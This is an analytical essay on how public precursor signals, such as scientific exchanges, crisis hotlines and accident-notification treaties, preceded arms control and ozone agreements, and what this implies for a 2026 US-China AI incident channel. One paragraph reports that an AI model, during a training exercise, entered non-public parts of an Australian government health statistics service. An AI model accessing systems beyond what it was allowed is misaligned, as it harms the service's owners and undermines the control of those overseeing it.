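# Precursor signals before arms control and environmental treaties, and their analogues for AI

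## What a precursor signal is, and the agreements examined

A precursor signal is a publicly observable development that precedes an international agreement and that an observer might use to anticipate it. In the decades before governments signed the best-known treaties on weapons and pollution, scientists from rival countries met, one side sometimes halted a programme without waiting for the other, and officials rehearsed inspections that no treaty yet required. Historians can trace how such events led to treaties, but people at the time did not know the outcome, and it is an open question whether noticing one of these events gave them good reason to expect an agreement.

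Most of the agreements in question belong to arms control, which means agreed limits on the testing, making, holding or use of weapons, and also measures against accidental war. The second half of that definition admits the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline limited no weapon at all, yet the White House (1963), announcing it, called it a "limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". The environmental case is the pair of ozone treaties of the 1980s, which in September 2009 became the first treaties in the history of the United Nations to reach universal participation, as UNEP's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* records. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme.)

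Governments now face the same forecasting problem over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judged a ban on all military uses of AI infeasible but thought limits on particular uses possible. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. One question about precursor signals is whether such a channel makes wider limits more likely.

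The word "publicly" in the definition excludes many steps that governments took in private. In February 1954 a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed to President Eisenhower that the government consider a moratorium on large nuclear tests, and by early April Secretary of State Dulles had suggested exploring an end to hydrogen bomb tests. *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), an internal government paper, records both steps. People outside government knew only of a call by Nehru, the Indian prime minister, on 2 April 1954 for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The U.S. State Department's *SALT I, 1969–1972* likewise documents a secret trip to Moscow by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, a month before the 1972 summit. Archives hold far more precursors than a newspaper reader could have seen at the time, and only the ones visible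 then are useful for forecasting.

### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty usually passes through six stages. A government first proposes it, either as a general idea or as a draft text. Official delegations then hold formal talks in a conference or a standing committee. When they agree on the wording, they adopt the text, and states then sign it, ratify it and bring it into force.

Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the process, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. It also obliges the signatory to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state commits to the terms only when it ratifies, which gives its government time after signing to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The terms bind from the date the treaty enters into force, and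 a treaty with many parties commonly sets a threshold for this. The Biological Weapons Convention, as the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov notes, needed ratification by 22 governments, including the three that held the treaty documents (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union). The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65.

A memorandum of understanding typically needs no ratification, which is why the hotline agreement took effect on the day the two delegates signed it. Other agreements come in two parts, a framework convention that sets general duties and procedures and a later protocol that adds specific obligations. The United Nations gives the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, adopted under the Vienna Convention, as an example of such a protocol.

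Signature is the best endpoint for measuring signals because it has a public date and marks when the negotiators have settled their differences. Later steps, such as ratification, often depend on separate domestic politics. Nixon sent the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate in August 1972, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it for more than two years because of a dispute over herbicides and riot-control agents under a different agreement, the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

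### Six agreements and their dates

| Agreement | First proposal | Start of formal talks | Signature | Entry into force | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | April 1962, inside a general disarmament plan; 12 December 1962, on its own | December 1962, in the Geneva disarmament committee | 20 June 1963 | 20 June 1963 | Set up an emergency teletype link between Washington and Moscow |
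| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 2 April 1954 | 31 October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | Banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| Biological Weapons Convention | March 1962, inside general disarmament plans; 10 July 1969, on its own | July 1969, in the Geneva disarmament committee | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | Banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and required states to destroy their stocks |
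| SALT I, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | January 1964 | 17 November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Limited missile defences without time limit and froze numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years |
| Vienna Convention, with the Montreal Protocol | April 1980 | 20 January 1982 | 22 March 1985; protocol 16 September 1987 | September 1988; protocol 1 January 1989 | Set general duties to protect the ozone layer; the protocol added limits on the chemicals that deplete it |
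| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1962, inside general disarmament plans; August 1968, as a separate agenda item | 17 March 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | Banned chemical weapons as a class, under international verification |

The first two columns of dates involve some judgement. The narrative printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on the hotline begins with plans for "general and complete disarmament", which would have abolished most weapons in one treaty. The United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in such a plan in April 1962. It did not propose the link as a separate measure until December, after the Cuban missile crisis. Bans on biological and chemical weapons also first appeared in the 1962 plans, so for those rows the table gives both the first appearance and the date on which the measure stood alone.

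The test ban is harder to date. A UN history, *The United Nations and Disarmament 1945–1970*, places the first suggestions in 1954. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* dates the negotiating effort from May 1955, when the Soviet Union included an end to tests in a wider disarmament proposal. Formal talks could be dated from 1955, when a five-nation UN subcommittee took up the subject; from 31 October 1958, when the three nuclear powers opened a dedicated conference in Geneva; or from 15 July 1963, when the meeting that produced the treaty began in Moscow. Depending on the choice, the talks lasted eight years, almost five years or three weeks.

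The U.S. State Department's history of the Biological Weapons Convention treats the British draft of July 1969 as the first to separate biological weapons from chemical ones. The strategic arms dates come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, which begins with an American suggestion in January 1964 that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on nuclear delivery vehicles.

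The start of the ozone treaties is well documented. UNEP's *Some Observations on the Preparation of a Global Framework Convention* (1982) reports that in April 1980 some delegations to UNEP's governing council suggested negotiating a convention. The council then created a working group of legal and technical experts, which first met in Stockholm in January 1982, and Finland and Sweden supplied a draft convention (1982) for that meeting. On chemical weapons, FAS's chronology shows the subject on the Geneva agenda from August 1968, but no working group until March 1980. The UN disarmament office refers to twelve years of negotiations, which runs from the creation of that working group to the adoption of the text in September 1992 and leaves out the previous twelve years.

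### Lead time and false alarms

Lead time is the interval between the first appearance of a signal and the signing of the agreement. It varies widely even within this small set. American officials held a trial inspection at a working chemical plant in February 1989 to rehearse the procedures, almost four years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, about 28 months before states signed the Biological Weapons Convention. On 2 July 1963, the Soviet leader Khrushchev publicly called for a test ban that left out underground explosions, 34 days before the treaty was signed.

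A lead time can be measured only after an agreement exists, by counting back from it. Before then, an observer sees only the signal, which may be a false alarm, meaning a signal that no agreement follows. The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy are a clear example. They had support from much of the public and from scientists who had worked on the bomb, and the United States proposed handing the production of fissile material to a UN authority, but that authority was never created. A paper excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* found that such radical schemes can win wide support that is "tenuous and fleeting".

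Whether a signal counts as a false alarm can depend on when one looks. On 1 July 1968 President Johnson announced that the Soviet Union had agreed to talks on strategic arms. Seven weeks later Soviet forces began the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the talks were put off indefinitely. At the end of 1968 an observer would reasonably have recorded a false alarm, but by the end of 1972 the same announcement would have counted as a success with a lead time of just under four years. Any count therefore needs a time limit fixed in advance, such as "an agreement within ten years". With a short limit, the chemical weapons talks count as a failure, while with a very long one, almost any signal will count as a success because some agreement will eventually follow it.

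Whether a signal counts as a false alarm also depends on how the agreement is defined. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified US documents, describes the 1963 treaty as a limited one that the three governments settled for. They had been trying since 1958 for a comprehensive ban, which would have covered underground tests too. The Geneva conference that opened in October 1958 was a false alarm if the agreement is the comprehensive ban, but a signal with a lead time of nearly five years if it is the limited treaty.

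### The likelihood ratio

To judge a signal one needs to know how often it precedes agreements and also how often it turns up in efforts that fail. The likelihood ratio divides the first frequency by the second:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{no agreement})}$$

In an invented example, ten efforts ended in agreement and ten failed. If the signal appeared in 8 of the 10 successes and 4 of the 10 failures, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is equally common in both groups and is not evidence either way. If the ratio is below 1, the signal is evidence against an agreement.

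The ratio measures the strength of the evidence, but a forecast also needs a starting estimate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of agreement after seeing the signal equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control "the exception rather than the rule", so suppose that only one effort in ten succeeds, which is odds of 1 to 9. A signal with a ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. Counting cases gives the same figure. Out of 100 efforts, 10 succeed and 8 of those show the signal, while 90 fail and 36 of those show it. An observer who predicted a treaty every time the signal appeared would be right 8 times out of 44.

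In this example, a forecaster learns more from the signal's absence than from its presence. The signal is missing from 2 of the 10 successes and 6 of the 10 failures, so it is one third as likely to be missing before a success as before a failure. With the same starting odds of 1 to 9, its absence lowers the odds of success to 1 to 27, a probability of a little under 4 percent.

Major treaties are few, so a ratio calculated from a dozen or so of them can only be rough. If the signal were unrelated to the outcome, a split at least as favourable as 8 against 4 would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

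### Why a study of successes cannot settle the matter

All six efforts in the table ended in a signature, so we can use them to estimate how often a signal appears before success, but not how often it appears before failure. Suppose again that a signal appears before 8 of 10 agreements. If it also appears in 8 of 10 failed efforts, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the signal has no predictive value. If it appears in all 10 failed efforts, the ratio is 0.8 and the signal is weak evidence against a coming treaty.

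Formal talks preceded every agreement in the table, but other formal talks have ended without one. Governments discussed banning the production of chemical and biological weapons at the Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1937 but reached no agreement. Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss safeguards against surprise attack and recessed without conclusive results. The three-power test ban conference sat almost continuously for more than three years before adjourning in January 1962 without a treaty.

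The sources have the same bias. Most government histories of arms control exist because a treaty exists, and they trace events back from the signature, picking out what led to it. The historian James Cameron argues that American leaders of the 1960s and 1970s used arms control as part of a broader strategy, but concedes that the strategy "looks far clearer in hindsight than it did at the time" (Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*). The remedy is to choose the signal first, then look for it with equal care in failed and successful efforts, using the same rule for what counts as an effort.

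Scharre and Lamberth include failures in their review, which runs from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They explain the outcomes mainly by how useful the weapon is, how horrible people think it is, whether a rule can be clear, whether anyone can verify it, and how many states must join. These conditions help to judge whether a ban is feasible, but most lack a date of first appearance, which is needed to calculate a lead time. They also define success as restraint in what states do, with or without a signed text. They would therefore count a treaty that everyone signs and several parties ignore as a failure, while a study that measures signals against signatures would count it as an agreement.

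### Causes and symptoms

A signal can have a high likelihood ratio because it helps bring the agreement about, for instance by giving negotiators a method of inspection they lacked, or because it is a visible effect of a decision that leaders have already made. Khrushchev's speech of 2 July 1963 looks like the second kind. The year before, the Soviet Union had rejected a ban that exempted underground tests, and the speech made public that its position had changed.

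The test ban as a whole can be read either way. The State Department's history credits the talks, saying that years of discussion had clarified views and narrowed the disagreements, so the final negotiation took only ten days. According to Cameron, Khrushchev's failure in Cuba persuaded him that confrontation had run its course, and both superpowers wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, which a ban on atmospheric tests would make much harder. On that account, most of what the public saw in the summer of 1963 (Kennedy's announcement on 10 June of talks in Moscow, the hotline on 20 June, Khrushchev's speech) followed from a change of policy that had already happened. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the change of policy may explain why the treaty came in 1963, while the long argument over verification explains why it covered only the environments in which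 both sides trusted their own detection.

Whether a signal is a cause or a symptom matters fairly little for forecasting. Symptoms predict as well as causes do, and sometimes better, because they appear after the hardest decisions have been made, though for the same reason they tend to give little warning. The difference is decisive for anyone who wants to bring an agreement about. Two rivals who install a hotline today improve their chances of further agreements if the original hotline was a cause of later ones. If it was only a symptom of a thaw in relations, they gain only a useful means of communication.

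The same event can also be a symptom of policy in one country and a cause of it in another. Nixon renounced biological weapons after an internal policy review, so his announcement expressed a decision Washington had already made. It was new information to other governments, and Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom responded by declaring that they had no such weapons and did not intend to make any. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons sixteen months after the announcement. The State Department's history gives this sequence but does not claim that Nixon's announcement caused the Soviet decision.

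Symptoms can also lead forecasters to miscalculate the odds. Forecasters who see two signals, each with a ratio of 2, may multiply them and conclude that the odds have risen fourfold. That is correct only if the signals occur independently of each other, both among successes and among failures. If both result from a single decision, the second adds little to the first, and the true combined ratio may be barely more than 2. Several of the events of June and July 1963 probably resulted from a single decision in this way.

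## Crises and emergency channels: the hotline and nuclear accident notification

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Before the crisis, both governments had publicly proposed something very similar, and anyone following the disarmament talks in the summer of 1962 could have compared the two proposals. Most accounts treat the agreement as a product of the crisis, which is partly right, because the crisis changed the terms on which the two governments would accept an idea they already shared.

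### Proposals for a direct line, 1958 to 1962

Fear of surprise attack led to the hotline. In 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to propose specific safeguards against such an attack, and it also expressed concern about accidental war, according to the State Department narrative reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Miller (2020) notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the idea of a direct link between leaders goes back at least to 1958, but neither the idea nor the expert conference on surprise attack made progress that year. Miller attributes the general failure of arms control in that period to Moscow and Washington disagreeing about what the dangers were and wanting different things from negotiation.

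The idea next appeared in plans for general disarmament. President Kennedy presented such a plan to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 1961. It included advance notice of military manoeuvres, observation posts at air bases and transport centres, and an international commission to study other risks, among them "failure of communication". The American draft treaty outline of 18 April 1962 proposed rapid and reliable communications among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General as a remedy.

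The Soviet draft treaty, submitted a month before the American one, had no provisions on accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. On 16 July 1962 the Soviet Union amended it to include a clause on better communications between heads of government and with the Secretary-General, almost identical to the American one. The amendments also called for exchanges of military missions and advance notice of large troop movements, which the United States had proposed too. They would also have banned joint manoeuvres, stopping both NATO and Warsaw Pact exercises.

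An observer who took the matching clauses for a precursor signal would have been right eleven months in advance, but would have had little reason for confidence. The State Department's narrative describes the Soviet measures as "not separable from the rest of the Soviet program", which was general and complete disarmament. The public texts of July 1962 did not show whether either government would sign the clause on its own.

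### What the Cuban crisis changed

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) recounts that on 27 October Khrushchev broadcast a reply to Kennedy over Radio Moscow because he could not wait for the diplomatic route. At one point Kennedy and his advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one reflected his intentions.

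On 12 December the United States gave the Geneva disarmament committee a working paper entitled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". It listed several measures, including the communications link, and the American delegation argued that governments could adopt them as a group or one at a time. According to the paper, it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link. The paper suggested keeping it for emergencies in general, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

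The Soviet Union accepted the hotline proposal on 5 April 1963. The two delegations signed a memorandum 76 days later, on 20 June, and the link began operating on 30 August. The memorandum required each government to take responsibility for the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously, and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. An annex divided the costs and specified the equipment and routes. A telegraph circuit would run through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier for use if the cable failed.

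Both sides had put the idea of a hotline in writing before the crisis, and the crisis made it possible to separate the hotline from general disarmament. It may also have helped that the hotline required little of either government, not even inspections. In this case at least, a frightening event helped a proposal that was already drafted, undemanding and easy to separate, but did not advance the more ambitious goal of general disarmament, which it might have made look more urgent.

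### How leaders used the line

The hotline's main test in its first decade was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the superpowers backed opposite sides. Neither leader used it in the weeks of rising tension before the war, but Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages once the fighting began. President Johnson used them to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted a ceasefire and was trying to restrain Israel. The State Department credits the line with preventing misunderstanding of American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

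The line also carried threats. On 10 June Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about an end to Israeli operations in Syria was "not borne out", and warned of Soviet military action if the war did not stop within hours. Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, recalled that Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast to show determination. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. Kissinger later wrote that he had used it during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure", and President Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

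Simon and Simon, two political scientists, point out that by the late 1960s both governments had ordinary diplomatic communications at least as fast as the hotline, yet leaders kept using it. They argue that choosing the hotline is itself a message, because a leader who uses it temporarily steps out of the role of distrustful adversary and invites the other to do the same. They expect this to work only when both leaders see the situation as a crisis and keep the exchange private between them, and they think it matters most when the leaders have no personal trust in each other. They acknowledge that the superpowers contained both of the wars they studied, those of 1967 and 1973, so the cases cannot show how often the line failed to produce trust. The threat of 10 June 1967 is also hard to reconcile with their argument, unless the hotline makes threats more believable as well as reassurances.

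The hotline has a mixed record as a signal of further agreements. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed it by 46 days, but both probably came from the same change of policy, and SALT I took almost nine more years. The two governments later improved the line in very different political climates. In September 1971, during the SALT talks, they agreed to add satellite circuits. In July 1984, less than eight months after the Soviet delegation had walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles, they agreed to add facsimile. Rivals can evidently improve emergency communications while arms control is going badly, and they may even be more eager to do so then, because the danger is greater. A new channel is therefore weak evidence that limits on weapons are coming.

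### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Only one of the two famous nuclear power accidents of the Cold War led to treaties, which allows a comparison that the hotline does not. On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died immediately, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The State Department sent the American regulator's reports to many countries. Some sent observers, and several reviewed their own emergency plans.

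No government pressed seriously for a treaty. Almost all the harm was inside the United States, and American regulators could fix the faults the accident had exposed. The changes that followed were voluntary or domestic. In December 1979 the American industry set up a body to inspect plants and compare their performance, and in 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began sending review teams to plants whose governments invited them. The IAEA also published guidelines, in 1984 on emergency assistance between states and in 1985 on reporting accidents whose radiation might cross a border. The guidelines were not binding, and at the time they would have looked like a minor result.

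Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. Workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation on 28 April, and the Soviet government admitted to an accident only after Swedish inquiries. It continued to play down the accident's seriousness. On 26 September, two conventions opened for signature in Vienna, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The experts who drafted them that summer could start from existing International Atomic Energy Agency guidelines.

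The notification convention requires a state to report an accident that has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that crosses a border and could affect safety in another country. The state must tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where, and then keep supplying information that helps them limit the harm. Each party names a contact point available at all hours. The convention does not regulate reactor safety, and governments adopted a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear plants only in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Like the Cuban missile crisis, Chernobyl quickly led to an agreement on communication, and agreements on conduct came later.

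### Conditions for a warning event to produce an agreement

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes suddenly when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political mood coincide. People who study AI governance often hope for a similar change after a "warning shot", an event serious enough to make future risks believable without being a global catastrophe. The record suggests that such an event leads to an international agreement only when several conditions hold.

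For a crisis to lead to an agreement, the harm, or the danger of it, has to cross borders, so that other governments have a stake. The cause has to be clear enough to prevent years of argument about who or what is to blame. A body that can convene rivals and draft legal text has to exist already, as the IAEA did in 1986, with the Soviet Union among its members. A solution has to be available, and governments' interests have to be close enough for them to adopt it. Chernobyl met all five conditions. The ozone negotiations also met them a year later, and governments already had a convention in place when they learned of the Antarctic ozone hole.

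The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, the IAEA was still in place, and the cause was plain, but governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. One explanation is that most of the damage stayed in Japan. Another is that the 1986 conventions already covered notification, so the easiest remedy had already been adopted. The two explanations have different implications for AI, which still lacks many of the basic institutions and agreements, and one case is not enough to distinguish between them.

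Like most treaty histories, these conditions rely on hindsight, and they have other weaknesses as a forecasting tool. "Aligned interests" nearly restates the result, since governments that sign an agreement have by definition found enough common ground to do so. Nobody can know before an accident whether its effects will cross a border. An observer can check in advance only whether a competent body exists and whether someone has already written the text. Both conditions were visible before the two successes here. The Geneva committee had two drafts of the communications clause in July 1962, and the IAEA had its guidelines in 1985.

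### American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Official talks on AI between the United States and China go back to the meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first session devoted to the subject, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments started again under President Trump, who agreed with Xi at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks were in the national interest because they would show Washington something of China's progress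 and vulnerabilities.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, at the end. Five days after the meeting, following Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed on both a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

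The two governments published nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange in or by November 2026, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and presented this name as agreed by both leaders, while the Chinese State Council's version uses "AI" instead.

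The governments differ more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further talks with Washington and in the same statement called for a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, in Japanese). A channel for reporting incidents is compatible with both positions, which may be part of why the governments could agree on one.

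Bessent described the American agenda more fully in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He confirmed that they had agreed on a direct line for serious incidents, and warned that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list these areas of work.

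Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions of what he said. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The second is much narrower, because it would not cover automated decisions below the level of a major operation. Either one goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is hard to hold anyone to an understanding that the public knows from a television interview, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how it would work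 by the end of November.

### Is the incident channel a hotline?

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1986 convention is at least as useful a comparison, because the channel's stated purpose is to report incidents.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Early notification convention, 1986 | US-China incident channel, early December 2026 |
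|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed memorandum with a technical annex | Treaty | Parallel public statements |
| Who communicates | Heads of government | National contact points and the IAEA | Not specified |
| Trigger | An emergency, left to the leaders' judgement | A release of radiation that may cross a border and affect safety | "AI incidents", undefined |
| Required content | None | What happened, when and where, with later updates | Not specified |
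| Next steps | None set | Further information on request | Not specified |

The missing trigger would matter little if the channel were a true hotline. American officials deliberately left "emergency" undefined in 1962, and the line worked because a president doesn't need a definition to know when to talk to a rival. A separate agreement on accidents first identified some of the circumstances for using it in 1971. Notification needs a clearer trigger because the government that has to report usually has the most to lose by reporting, as Moscow did after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and a loose trigger lets it decide that nothing reportable has happened. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche also warns that without shared criteria for an alert or a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical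 failure for an attack.

An incident from June 2026 shows how hard the line may be to draw. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The incident crossed a border but involved no Chinese system. Under the logic of the 1986 convention, the warning would go to Australia. It would not clearly belong in a bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing, even though both governments might want to know that a model had behaved this way.

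Experts who discussed the channel at the Brookings Institution in October wanted to begin modestly. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, proposed "selective sharing", which would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding restraints. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, said arms control was not a suitable framework for now, citing differences over what the risks are and a lack of the data that such negotiations would need.

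Lewis's reasons closely resemble Miller's explanation of why arms control failed in the late 1950s, and the comparison with 1958 holds for the underlying dispute but not for the channel itself. The idea of a direct link won no acceptance in 1958, but two heads of state accepted one in 2026, separately from their disputes over chips and trade. The hotline needed the Cuban crisis to reach that step. The channel is therefore closest to the hotline's position on 5 April 1963, when Moscow had accepted the principle but the delegations had not yet written the memorandum. Writing it took 76 days. By 5 December 2026, 71 days had passed since the White House announcement, so the absence of a signed text is not yet a sign of failure.

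An important difference from 1963 is that no AI disaster preceded the agreement. Public alarm had risen sharply by September, and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes warnings from AI researchers and company executives in the weeks before the summit. But nothing had frightened the two governments as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. This could be encouraging, since it suggests that governments can want a channel without a recent scare. It could also mean that neither government will put much effort into the details. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

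The channel was also part of a wider improvement in relations, with a trade truce, a board to negotiate tariff cuts and an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists among the summit's results. To that extent the channel is a symptom of better relations, and the summit, the dialogue and the channel together amount to little more than one signal. The military memorandum may prove more informative than the AI channel. If the governments sign it promptly, with named offices and procedures, and leave the AI channel as a sentence in a press release, that will be good evidence of which danger they take more seriously. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Press reports do not make clear whether the AI dialogue held the exchange it had promised for November.

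## Scientific exchange between rivals and shared assessments

American and Soviet scientists began meeting to discuss nuclear weapons in July 1957, six years before their governments signed a treaty on testing them. The first meeting, in the Canadian village of Pugwash, brought together 22 scientists, four of them Soviet. The Pugwash conferences are the best-known example of track two, meaning unofficial meetings between experts from rival states who often have links to their governments. Official expert talks followed in 1958.

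Scientific exchange can lead to an agreement in three ways. Experts can settle facts that negotiators would otherwise dispute, such as the smallest hidden explosion a network of instruments would detect. They can take home an idea that their own leaders had not considered or had rejected. They can also get to know people in the other country whom officials later use as intermediaries. A forecaster can usually see only the agreed facts at the time, because experts publish them in a joint report. Evidence that an idea reached a leader, or that a friendship helped a negotiation, mostly appears decades later in memoirs and archives.

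### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study whether instruments could detect violations of a test ban. Khrushchev at first refused, arguing that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but accepted a month later. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty), the two governments expected different things from the experts' meeting. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Moscow took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while Washington wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

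The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August. The West sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. James Fisk led the Americans, with the physicists Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence and about a dozen scientific advisers. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, had a high-ranking diplomat on his team. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA released in 1993, Scoville recalls that the Soviet side spent two days trying to make the West promise to stop testing if the conference succeeded. The Soviets then asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and dropped the demand.

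The experts soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal explosions in the air, and that sound would reveal explosions in the oceans. Only seismic waves reveal a deep underground test, and earthquakes produce them too. The conference accepted one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards, whereas an earthquake should cause a downward first movement at some stations. Western experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations for each event. They had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier in September 1957.

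Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events down to one kiloton. The Soviet Union had proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise designed around five kilotons, and both sides accepted it. It called for 170 to 180 posts, including 60 on islands and about ten on ships. Each land post would need around 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 posts would be on Soviet territory. The network would identify 90 percent of the earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of five kilotons or more. The remaining events, 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one, would need on-site inspection.

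Scoville counted three political concessions by the Soviet side: sampling flights over its territory with foreign observers on board, the number of posts, and the principle of inspection. Soviet experts also gave way on acoustic detection after three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the detection ranges in the Soviet draft were far too long. The conference did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted every unidentified event to qualify for inspection automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

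### How new data upset the conclusions

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower responded to its report by proposing formal negotiations on a test ban and offering to suspend American testing for a year. The talks opened on 31 October. The agreement on the facts lasted about four and a half months. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that underground tests in Nevada the previous October, part of the Hardtack II series, had shown that detection was much harder than the experts had thought.

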